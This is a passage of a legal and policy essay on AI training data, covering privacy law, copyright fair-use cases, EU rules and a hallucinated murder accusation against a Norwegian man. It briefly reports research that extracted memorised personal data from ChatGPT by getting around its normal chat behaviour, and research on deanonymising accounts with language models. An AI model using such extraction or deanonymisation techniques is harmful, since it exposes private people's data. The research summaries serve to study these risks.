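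In December 2025 the FTC also withdrew its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, partly because of burdens on AI innovation, according to Hogan Lovells. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) reports that Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the agency, has named children's privacy as a priority.

In 2022 X, then called Twitter, paid 150 million dollars after the FTC found that it had used phone numbers and email addresses given for account security to target advertising. The resulting order would normally run for twenty years, but in 2026 X asked the FTC to end it, arguing among other things that ending it is critical to American leadership in AI. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) points out that X already trains its chatbot Grok on American users' posts by default,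 so the order has hardly prevented training. Comments on the request closed on 2 July, and the FTC does not appear to have announced a decision. Without the order, X would still have to keep its promises, but it would no longer face a fine the first time it broke one.

### The settings on chatbots

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained its Claude models on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out. Existing users saw a notice with the training switch already on, and had to make a choice to keep using the service. The change applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed, but not to business customers. The switch also determines how long Anthropic keeps conversations, which is five years if the user allows training and thirty days if not.

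In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to cover data they already held could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic announced its change and did not apply it to old chats that users left untouched, so Section 5 offers little protection against a change made this way. But reopening an old chat brought its earlier messages under the new terms, an effect users could easily have overlooked.

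King and colleagues' findings allow a comparison with OpenAI and Google, whose policies they describe as of May 2025.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Unless the user refuses | Unless the user refuses | Unless the user refuses; for users aged 13 to 18, only if they agree |
| Storage | Five years, or 30 days for users who refuse | Some chats indefinitely | 18 months, which users can change to 3 or 36; three years for chats that human reviewers have read |

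OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues think this wording plays on users' guilt, since refusing sounds like letting others down. OpenAI and Google also offer temporary chats, which they do not train on. OpenAI deletes these chats after 30 days and Google after three. Google warns users not to type in anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

The Stanford researchers compared six companies that account for perhaps 90% of the American chatbot market. They collected 28 documents, sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's privacy act, and had a second person check each coder's work. Because they studied policies, they could show what the companies reserve the right to do but not what they do. Policies are still the right thing to study in a system built on notice, because the FTC can hold a company to what it says.

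Many of those words are hard to find. King and colleagues needed at least six documents to understand OpenAI's handling of chats, and nearly every company explained some practices only in help pages or secondary policies. Amazon's main policy did not mention AI training, and the finding that all six companies train on chats by default rests, for Amazon, on a notice inside the chatbot. The study is also inconsistent about Google. Its text puts Google among the companies without a clear way to opt out, while its summary table lists an opt-out for Google. Google does have a setting, but users who turn it off also lose their chat history.

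Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Anthropic does not allow minors to use its chatbot, Microsoft does not train on their chats, and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI appeared to treat teenagers' data like everyone else's. The companies usually exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in, so individuals have less protection by default. In *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, Barrett (2026) found in September that most major chatbots still train on consumers' conversations by default.

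### What California adds

California's privacy act gives residents rights regardless of what a company has promised. They can find out what data a business holds about them, correct or delete it, opt out of its sale or sharing, and limit some uses of sensitive data. The act also contains versions of data minimisation and purpose limitation. The state's privacy agency enforces the opt-out. In November 2026 FedEx agreed to pay nearly three million dollars over claims that it had passed website visitors' data to advertisers without telling them or letting them refuse, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*.

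The opt-out gives people limited protection against AI training. A company that trains its own model on its own users' chats is not selling the data, so users cannot stop the training by opting out of sales. The right to limit the use of sensitive data applies only to data that a business uses to infer characteristics about a person, and a developer could say that it only wants to improve its model's language.

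AB 1008, a California amendment in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. European regulators have argued for years over whether model weights can contain personal data. California's rule depends on what the system can output, which a person can test by asking it questions. A user whose chat details resurface in a chatbot's answers therefore has a good argument that the right to deletion covers the model. The amendment does not specify how a developer must comply.

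Two limits keep most scraped text outside these rights. The right to deletion has covered only information that a business collected from the consumer, and scrapers collect it from websites. The act also excludes publicly available information, which it defines broadly. The definition includes whatever a business reasonably believes the consumer has lawfully made public, and whatever the consumer told someone who then passed it on, unless the consumer had restricted it to a specific audience. If Jonas mentioned his epilepsy to Mina without asking her to keep it to herself, a developer could argue that it became publicly available when she posted it. If he told her in confidence, the exclusion should not apply, but he would have to prove a conversation that the developer knew nothing about.

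Since January 2026, California has also required developers to publish summaries of their training data. King and colleagues expect little from the law because it requires only general descriptions and is hard to enforce. Jonas might learn from a summary that a developer used web forums, but probably not which ones.

### Illinois and the faces of strangers

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 bars private companies from collecting a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry unless they first inform that person in writing and obtain a written release. The rule applies whether or not the person is a customer. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving further harm. In 2021 the law firm Perkins Coie counted nearly 900 proposed class actions under the act and knew of no other state biometric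 law that let individuals sue.

This is enforceable opt-in consent, and it changed behaviour well before the FTC acted. Chopra attributed Everalbum's greater care in Illinois, Texas and Washington to those states' laws. The Illinois act was also used against Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine by scraping billions of photos of people who had never heard of the company. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide.

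In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man without a Facebook account sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act because Facebook had analysed his face in photos that friends uploaded. The federal appeals court accepted that the act protects people who are not users, even when getting their consent is impractical. But it ruled against him because the act covers only data that can identify someone, and the numerical signatures that Facebook made of non-users' faces could not.

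The Illinois act does not treat an ordinary photograph as biometric data, so training an image generator on a photo may fall outside it if the developer never extracts a face scan. The act does not cover text, so it would protect Jonas's face from Everalbum's software but not a sentence about his epilepsy.

### Objections to notice and consent

Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that a typical privacy policy took about ten minutes to read and that an American internet user visited more than 1,400 different websites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take roughly 240 hours, or six working weeks. The estimate leaves out time spent comparing policies or rereading them after changes. It also assumes that people would read every word, which nobody needs to do for a site they glance at once. But even a tenth of that time is more than most people would spend, and a chatbot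 with six documents to read adds to the total.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that better notices would not solve the problem. People find it hard to judge distant risks, and they deal with too many companies to manage each relationship separately. Harm often comes from combining pieces of data, so a person who agrees to ten harmless disclosures cannot know what the eleventh will reveal. The German judges of 1983 had made the same observation about linked records and concluded that the state had to justify itself. Solove concluded that the law should place more limits on companies, whatever people have agreed to, while leaving room for individual choice.

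This criticism is stronger for training than for storage. A user who lets a company store a chat can picture the file and ask for its deletion, but one who lets the company train on it agrees to slight changes in billions of weights, and even the developer cannot predict their effects. If a user leaves a training setting on because they never noticed it, that is weak evidence that they made a decision about those changes.

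Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* (2025) that scraping conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, including consent, transparency, purpose limitation and the 1973 idea that people should have some control over their records. Companies have got away with it by treating anything accessible online as free to take. Solove and Hartzog do not want to ban scraping, which search engines, archives and researchers rely on, but would allow it only where it serves the public interest. Scraping shows the limit of notice and consent more clearly than the reading-time estimate does, because even someone who spent 240 hours reading privacy policies would find none addressed to people whose data a developer scraped.

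### The defence

People want different things, and notice and consent lets them choose. When Everalbum finally asked, about three in four of those who answered kept face recognition on, and a rule against it would have overridden their choice. Competition also offers some choice. King and colleagues mention that Apple does not train its AI on users' data and that Proton keeps no record of what people tell its chatbot. Meador gave the regulator's side of the argument, saying that the FTC does not come in from outside to tell everyone how to run their business.

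The American system is also easier for companies to comply with. A Korean company that wants to use customers' original data for AI must apply for approval, and a European company must document a balancing test before it starts. An American company has to describe its practices and stick to the description, which a small firm can manage. Microsoft says that varied real conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references, so users benefit too.

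The argument from choice is strongest where a company asks users a clear question, as Everalbum eventually did. It supports opt-in as much as opt-out, because both let people agree, and King and colleagues recommend opt-in for training. The argument from innovation is harder to assess. American developers lead the field, but many other things explain that, and Anthropic built competitive models while it trained on consumer chats only with permission. Its later change of policy suggests that it valued the extra data, but does not show how much the data improved its models.

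Notice and consent is easy for companies partly because other people bear the burden. Ever's users vouched for everyone in their albums, so the company did not have to ask the people in the pictures, who lost their say without noticing.

### Mina's switch and Jonas's lack of one

Suppose Mina, who lives in California, asks a chatbot how to help her neighbour Jonas during a seizure. She can turn off training first, use a temporary chat, or delete the conversation afterwards and invoke her rights under the state's act. If the company trains on the chat after she has refused, the FTC could charge it with deception and, if the commissioners still favour the remedy, demand that it delete the model. If she leaves training on, the company may use everything she wrote about Jonas.

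Her old forum post is harder to control. If the forum promised never to pass posts on to AI developers and broke that promise, the FTC could pursue the forum, as it pursued OkCupid, but the developer, like Clarifai, would probably face no charge. If the forum promised nothing, Mina has no federal complaint against the forum or the developer.

Jonas has no account, so he cannot switch anything off. He can ask the developer what it holds about him and demand that it correct anything false, but the exclusion for public information may defeat both requests. His best protection may be a statement the developer made to its own customers. King and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it trains its models not to repeat personal data that happened to be in the training material, even when asked. If Claude regularly disclosed such data, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. Section 5 gives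 private individuals no right to sue, so Jonas could only complain to the agency.

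## Fair use: the Anthropic and Meta book cases

The FTC can rarely help people whose writing a developer scraped, because it mostly acts on promises a company made to its own customers. Authors have a stronger claim because copyright gives them the exclusive right to copy their work, whether or not they dealt with the copier. A developer cannot train on a text without copying it. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco decided, two days apart, whether Anthropic and Meta could train on books without permission. Both companies won on training, but the judges' reasons partly contradict each other.

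### How judges weigh the four factors

Once an author shows that someone copied a protected work, the copier must show that the copying was fair use. The judge weighs the four factors without a fixed formula.

Under purpose and character, judges mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original. A search engine that copies photographs as thumbnails to help people find them passes this test. Commercial use counts against the copier but is not decisive. The nature of the work matters because copyright protects novels more strongly than factual writing. The amount copied must be reasonable for the purpose. For example, Google could scan whole books for a search tool because its users saw only short snippets.

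The effect on the market is usually the most important factor. Judges ask what would happen to the author's sales if everybody copied in the same way. Only substitution counts as harm, so if a parody destroys demand for a book, that loss does not weigh against the parodist.

### Anthropic's seven million pirated books

Anthropic wanted to own "all the books in the world", according to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from collections it knew were pirated. From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept all the files in a central library, including those it had decided never to train on. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber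 and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued.

Alsup treated the training and the library as separate uses. He called the training transformative, "spectacularly so", and compared Claude to a reader who becomes a writer. The plaintiffs argued that trained models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He accepted that a market for licensing books to AI developers could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

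The authors also said that Anthropic's models had memorised their books. Alsup assumed that this was true and that a model could recite the books almost word for word. He still found the training fair, because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users, and the authors did not claim that any copied text had reached users. If any did, he wrote, the authors could bring a different case.

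Alsup allowed the scanned library because each digital file had replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. He ruled that the pirated library was not fair use, since Anthropic could have bought those books. He doubted that later training could ever excuse piracy, but he did not have to decide this, because Anthropic had kept pirated books that it no longer meant to train on. He ordered a trial on damages.

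Alsup certified a class of copyright holders, and in August 2025 Anthropic settled before trial for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 books, or a little over $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and the copies it had made from them. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

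Everalbum had to destroy its face recognition models over a misleading help article, while Anthropic kept its models after downloading millions of pirated books. Alsup had already ruled that Anthropic's training was lawful, so the authors had little basis for demanding the models.

### Meta and the missing evidence

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta over its Llama models in a case before Judge Vince Chhabria. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) reports that Meta considered spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that individual authors, not their publishers, usually held the rights to license books for AI. In spring 2023, after staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on books from LibGen. It also trained its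 models not to repeat protected text. Even with prompts designed to extract the books, neither side's expert could get the models to reproduce more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any book.

Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. Unlike Alsup, he judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, so the pirated source alone did not defeat Meta's defence. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time writing normally takes. He called the resulting harm market dilution. He thought readers would still buy Agatha Christie's novels, but AI-generated novels might prevent the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing.

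The authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. They relied instead on the short extracts and on lost licensing income, but Chhabria, like Alsup, held that authors have no right to the licensing market. Meta won, but only against these thirteen authors. Publishers Weekly quotes Chhabria's prediction that plaintiffs "will often win" with better evidence of market effects. According to Barry Sookman (2025), Chhabria dismissed their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) two days later because it depended on the copying being unlawful. The order did not resolve whether Meta had illegally passed books on to other users of the file-sharing network while downloading them.

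Dilution describes more realistically how language models affect a market, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of copyright law. Chhabria himself said that nobody can own a style. If an AI romance novel copies no protected wording, an author who objects to it is objecting to competition, which Alsup thought the law permits. Neither judge had figures on how many readers had switched to AI books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* rightly notes that both rulings depended on the evidence before the judge.

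### An appeals court rules against a developer

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes a decision of 29 September 2026 as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The developer, ROSS Intelligence, lost. The start-up, which closed in 2021, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions in them from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment.

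In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the reasoning factor by factor. ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote. The judges looked at the finished product, which helped lawyers find relevant law just as Westlaw did, and considered the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free judgments, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker.

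The table shows which side each factor favoured.

| | Anthropic, training | Anthropic, pirated library | Meta, training | ROSS, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Authors | ROSS, slightly |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Authors | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
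| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The judges emphasised that ROSS's software generated no text of its own, but lawyers expect other parties to test the reasoning in pending cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Mills reads the decision much more broadly, as denying fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Brinsa's narrower account, in which ROSS lost on the market factor because it was building a substitute for Westlaw, fits the opinion better. On that account, a general assistant trained on novels would still have a good defence, but a chatbot trained on news articles to answer questions about the news would have a weaker one.

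Interest groups reacted predictably. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. No appeals court appears to have ruled yet on whether training a generative model is fair use.

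### Mina's words and Jonas's illness

Merger also affects Mina's copyright claim. Her forum post as a whole may be original enough for copyright, but there are few ways to write that a neighbour has epilepsy, so she probably has no copyright in that sentence alone.

Copyright can protect a sentence but not the fact it states. In the leading Supreme Court decision, *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher had copied more than a thousand listings from a phone company's white pages. The Court held that names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and that listing them alphabetically is not creative. The listings were personal data, but the subscribers had no part in the case because the only question was whether the phone company could stop the publisher from using its list.

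The book cases also left out the people the books describe. Anthropic copied Graeber's *The Good Nurse*, about a real hospital nurse who murdered patients, and Meta copied Rachel Louise Snyder's *No Visible Bruises*, about domestic violence. The Anthropic settlement can pay Graeber and his publisher, but the victims' families have no claim to the money and had no say in the training, even though the book may describe the worst events of their lives.

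Mina's own claim is worth little in practice. In the United States, an author must normally register a work before suing over it, and hardly anyone registers a forum post. The fixed damages that made Anthropic's piracy so expensive are available only to those who registered in time. The settlement covers only registered books that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number.

Even an author with a registered copyright gets no opt-out. If training is fair use, a developer may legally ignore a notice saying "no AI training", and if it is not, the developer needs permission, which amounts to an opt-in. Chhabria expected most developers that lost on fair use to pay for a licence and carry on, and they would have to stop only if they could not or would not pay. The thirteen authors had not asked him to make Meta retrain its models without their books.

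Website operators may have another way to refuse. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, partly under the DMCA's rules against circumventing technical protections. If such claims succeed, an operator could enforce a refusal by putting a barrier in front of its pages, though Jonas would again depend on the forum to do so.

### Europe's opt-out for rightholders

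European copyright law has no general fair use defence, but it has an exception for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of texts and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for this purpose, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for works online. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research organisations, which rightholders cannot opt out of.

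The photographer Robert Kneschke relied on the opt-out in his lawsuit against LAION, the German non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset. In 2021 LAION had copied one of his pictures from a photo agency's website to check with software whether the caption matched the image. The agency's terms, written in ordinary prose, prohibited automated copying. DLA Piper's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION* (2025) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025.

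The judges held that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can interpret it and automatically leave the work out. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains that they applied this test to the technology of late 2021, when programs could not reliably understand a website's terms, and doubts that a court would decide the same way about copying done in 2025. Other courts have disagreed about the standard. In 2024 judges in Amsterdam required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, while in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a publicly accessible policy against scraping.

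Kneschke would have lost even with a valid reservation, because the Hamburg judges also counted LAION as a research organisation. LAION-5B contains only links, so a commercial developer using the dataset would have had to make its own copy of the photograph. For that copy, it would have had to rely on Article 4 and respect a valid reservation. The opt-out can therefore work against commercial copying if the signal is still attached to the work when the developer copies it.

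Mina could write a reservation into her post, and a modern crawler could probably recognize it. Jonas cannot make one, because only the copyright holder can. In Europe, a developer that satisfies the copyright exception must still comply with the GDPR, so Jonas keeps his right to object.

The first case on generative AI and copyright before the EU's highest court is *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, brought by a Hungarian publisher. It began when someone asked Google's Gemini chatbot about one of the publisher's articles, which described a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In his advice to the court on 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) found nothing to suggest that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical and answered them only provisionally. In his view, training involves copying protected works.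 The general limits on copyright exceptions forbid conflict with a work's normal exploitation and unreasonable harm to the rightholder, but he saw no reason in them to narrow the exception for text and data mining.

Szpunar treated the chatbot's answers separately. When Gemini retrieves articles from the web to answer a question, he considers this an online use of a press publication, a use over which publishers have their own right. The court has not yet decided and need not follow him. The singer is not a party, and the case does not concern what Gemini may say about him. Szpunar remarked that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

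### Copies inside the model

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court took a stricter view of memorisation than Alsup had. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained copies of them, even though these existed only as numerical values spread across the model. It held that the mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because these no longer serve any analysis. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

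Alsup assumed almost the same facts and found no infringement, because a filter kept the text from the public. Under the Munich reasoning a filter would not be enough, since the copy in the weights is already unlawful. This gives a rightholder a much stronger argument for changing the model itself, but it does not mean Jonas can demand the same. The Munich court relied on the model's ability to reproduce long passages that many websites repeat, whereas Mina posted her sentence once. Whether weights contain personal data is a separate dispute under the GDPR.

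The judges rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had also violated the songwriters' right of personality by attributing garbled versions of the lyrics to them. This claim was the part of the case closest to Jonas's problem, a false statement connected with a named person.

### Should privacy law borrow the balancing?

Fair use lets a judge consider a new technology without first fitting it into a list of permitted purposes. One can argue that privacy law needs the same freedom. Judges in Cologne had to stretch a ruling on search engines to get round the GDPR's ban on using health data, and an open balancing test would have let them state what they were weighing. Fair use also puts the burden of proof on the copier. American law has already borrowed from fair use on a small scale. In 2001 the California Supreme Court used copyright's idea of transformative use to decide when an artist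 may sell pictures of a celebrity without consent, though it declined to adopt the other fair use factors wholesale.

Applying the four factors to Jonas shows why that caution was sensible. Training on Mina's post is transformative. The post is published and factual, which favours the developer, although the fact it reveals is his illness. Copying all of it is reasonable because models learn better from complete texts. Jonas does not sell information about his epilepsy, so training harms no market for it. He loses on every factor because they measure an author's interest in selling work, which he does not have.

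A legislator could replace the fair use factors with ones that consider how sensitive the data are instead of how creative the work is, and how the use affects the person instead of how it affects sales. The result would closely resemble the GDPR's existing balancing test for legitimate interests, but without the duties to inform people, accept objections and erase data. Someone in Jonas's position would have to find out about the training and sue, with no regulator to complain to and probably too little in damages to interest a lawyer.

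One part of the market factor would still improve data protection. Anthropic argued that the loss of a single book sale was too small to matter, and Alsup answered that the test is what would happen if everyone could do the same. The Cologne judges allowed Meta's training partly because any single detail was unlikely to reappear in the output. Under Alsup's approach, they would have asked how many of the people whose illness a neighbour has posted about would eventually find it in a chatbot's answer if every developer trained this way.

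## The Holmen complaint: what a chatbot says about a named person

Copyright protects text that people have written, so it does not help someone who objects to what a chatbot generates about them. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

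Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. These details would make the story more believable to anyone who knows him. noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, writing that the story could damage his private life if it reached people in his home town (noyb, 2025).

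This was noyb's second complaint about a false answer. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, was on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI could only block certain prompts. Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision.

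### Whether a false answer breaks the law

Under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, personal data must be accurate, and a company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate in view of its purpose. noyb argues that the answer was personal data about Holmen, that it was false, and that OpenAI had not taken every reasonable step. noyb also treats OpenAI's terms as an admission, because they warn that output may not reflect real people or facts accurately. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the story and "fine-tune" the model, meaning train it further on selected examples, until its answers about Holmen were accurate.

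OpenAI had already answered the same charge in Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened formal proceedings over ChatGPT in January 2024. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended the proceedings, records OpenAI's defence. The company said that a pop-up warned users about errors, that studies put its error rate below its main competitors', and that anyone could request a correction. It said it would then try to train the mistake out of the model and, if that failed, keep the person's details out of the answers.

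OpenAI repeated this at a hearing on 11 April 2024, eighteen days before noyb filed Schrems's complaint. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had concluded that training would not fix the date. But the fallback works badly for a public figure, because blocking false details about him also blocks the true ones.

The law's reference to purpose also lets OpenAI argue that ChatGPT exists to produce plausible text, not to keep records. A taskforce of the European data protection authorities addressed this argument in a preliminary report on ChatGPT in May 2024. It accepted that developers train a model to generate text and not necessarily to supply facts, but it expected that users would take the answers as accurate, including answers about people. It considered warnings useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

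In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks think that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The distinction makes sense for a crime story that a user has asked ChatGPT to write with Holmen's name in it. Holmen's own case falls on the factual side, because he asked a factual question and got an answer in the style of a news report. It should not matter that the answer was untrue. The European authorities wrote in 2007 that information need not be true to be personal data, and a right to correct false data would otherwise be meaningless.

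### Four routes to a statement about a person

A chatbot can make a statement about Jonas by reproducing memorised text, by association, by inference or invention, or by searching the web. The user sees the same fluent prose in each case, but what the developer could do about the statement depends on how the chatbot produced it.

Memorisation has the clearest evidence behind it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate 600,000 texts. They selected 1,800 that looked memorised and checked them against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data. GPT-2 had copied 604 of them from its training data. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news reports, and 32 contained contact details, which in half the cases belonged to private people.

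Two years later Milad Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT itself in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about 200 dollars in fees, and 16.9% of the generated texts they examined contained memorised identifying details. ChatGPT had seemed to memorise very little until they found a way around its normal chat behaviour, so the absence of memorised text in an ordinary conversation is weak evidence that the model has memorised none.

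An attacker could not control which text these attacks recovered, and so could not simply target Jonas. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2022) also found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times more often than one that occurred once. OpenAI told the Garante that it deduplicates its data, which the decision describes as letting the model learn only from information that appears several times on the web, in order to reduce data about ordinary people. Deduplication normally means removing repeated copies, so the description may be garbled. On either reading, Mina's single post is unlikely to resurface word for word, although Carlini and colleagues found memorised passages that appeared in only one training document.

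A model can associate a person with facts without storing any passage about them. If many texts mention a person's name near the same facts, training shifts the weights so that the name makes those facts more likely in an answer. This works well for celebrities, but it can also connect people to the wrong facts. heise online reports that a chatbot described a longtime court reporter as a criminal, apparently because his name appeared next to the crimes in his articles, all of which may have been accurate.

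In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), Dimitri Staufer and Kirsten Morehouse measured what models associate with the names of private people. They audited eight models with a tool that lets people check their own names, and 303 EU residents took part in the study of its results. For ordinary participants, GPT-4o got eleven kinds of characteristic right at least 60% of the time, including gender, hair colour and languages. This does not show that the model was trained on information about these people, because a first name usually reveals gender, and a full name often suggests a country and therefore a likely language and hair colour. But a correct guess can be as unwelcome as a memorised fact, and 72% of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names.

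Models can also infer facts that no text states. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess characteristics such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. If Mina wrote that Jonas had given up driving for a year after a collapse and now took tablets at fixed hours, a model could probably infer that he had epilepsy, even if she never used the word.

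The model invents details through the same mechanism, but with less information to draw on. Holmen's answer began by calling him a Norwegian who "gained attention due to a tragic event". Because the model generates each token to fit the ones before it, the answer was then likely to describe a tragedy, and a plausible account of one in Norway would include a place, a date and a prison sentence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the model produced that opening. One plausible reason is that private people's full names often appear in the press only when something terrible has happened.

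A model can't work out a birthday such as Schrems's from patterns, so it must either have learned the date or guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) use this to derive a lower limit on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but they argue that it often doesn't, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and some credit for a lucky guess. In April 2025 OpenAI published results on PersonQA, its own test of public facts about people, which the models answered without web access. Its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions, twice the rate of the older o1, partly because it attempted more of them.

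With web search, the program fetches current pages and the model writes its answer from them. According to heise online, ChatGPT stopped telling the murder story once it could search the internet, which ended Holmen's problem in practice. Search also makes errors easier to trace, and a page should eventually drop out of the answers after its owner deletes it.

Jonas would be worse off, since a search can find Mina's post even if training left no trace of it. An agent can also combine pages to identify somebody whom no single page names, so a description like "the man at number 12" gives little protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues had language models look for the people behind pseudonymous accounts. Their method identified up to 68% of the accounts while getting 90% of its matches right.

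### Whether the weights contain personal data

A person can always complain about a chatbot's answer. The rights to access, correction and erasure also apply to the model itself only if its weights contain personal data.

The Hamburg data protection commissioner denied this in a discussion paper of July 2024, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. His office argued that a model stores numerical relations between fragments of words, called tokens, rather than names and sentences. No single token or number refers to a person in the way that an IP address or a car's identification number can, and a chatbot that gives a correct fact about someone may only have produced a probable sequence of tokens. The office knew of the extraction studies but thought that such attacks could require disproportionate effort, which under EU case law counts against treating information as personal data. OpenAI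 argued similarly at its Italian hearing that data have "dematerialised" once it has split them into tokens for training.

The Hamburg office concluded that people could assert their rights over a chatbot's input and output but not over the model. It also concluded that if a developer had broken data protection law in training, another company could still lawfully use the finished model. This second conclusion helps the many firms and public bodies that run models they did not train.

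The EDPB took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024*, which the DPC had requested while examining Meta's plans. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. In assessing both, authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

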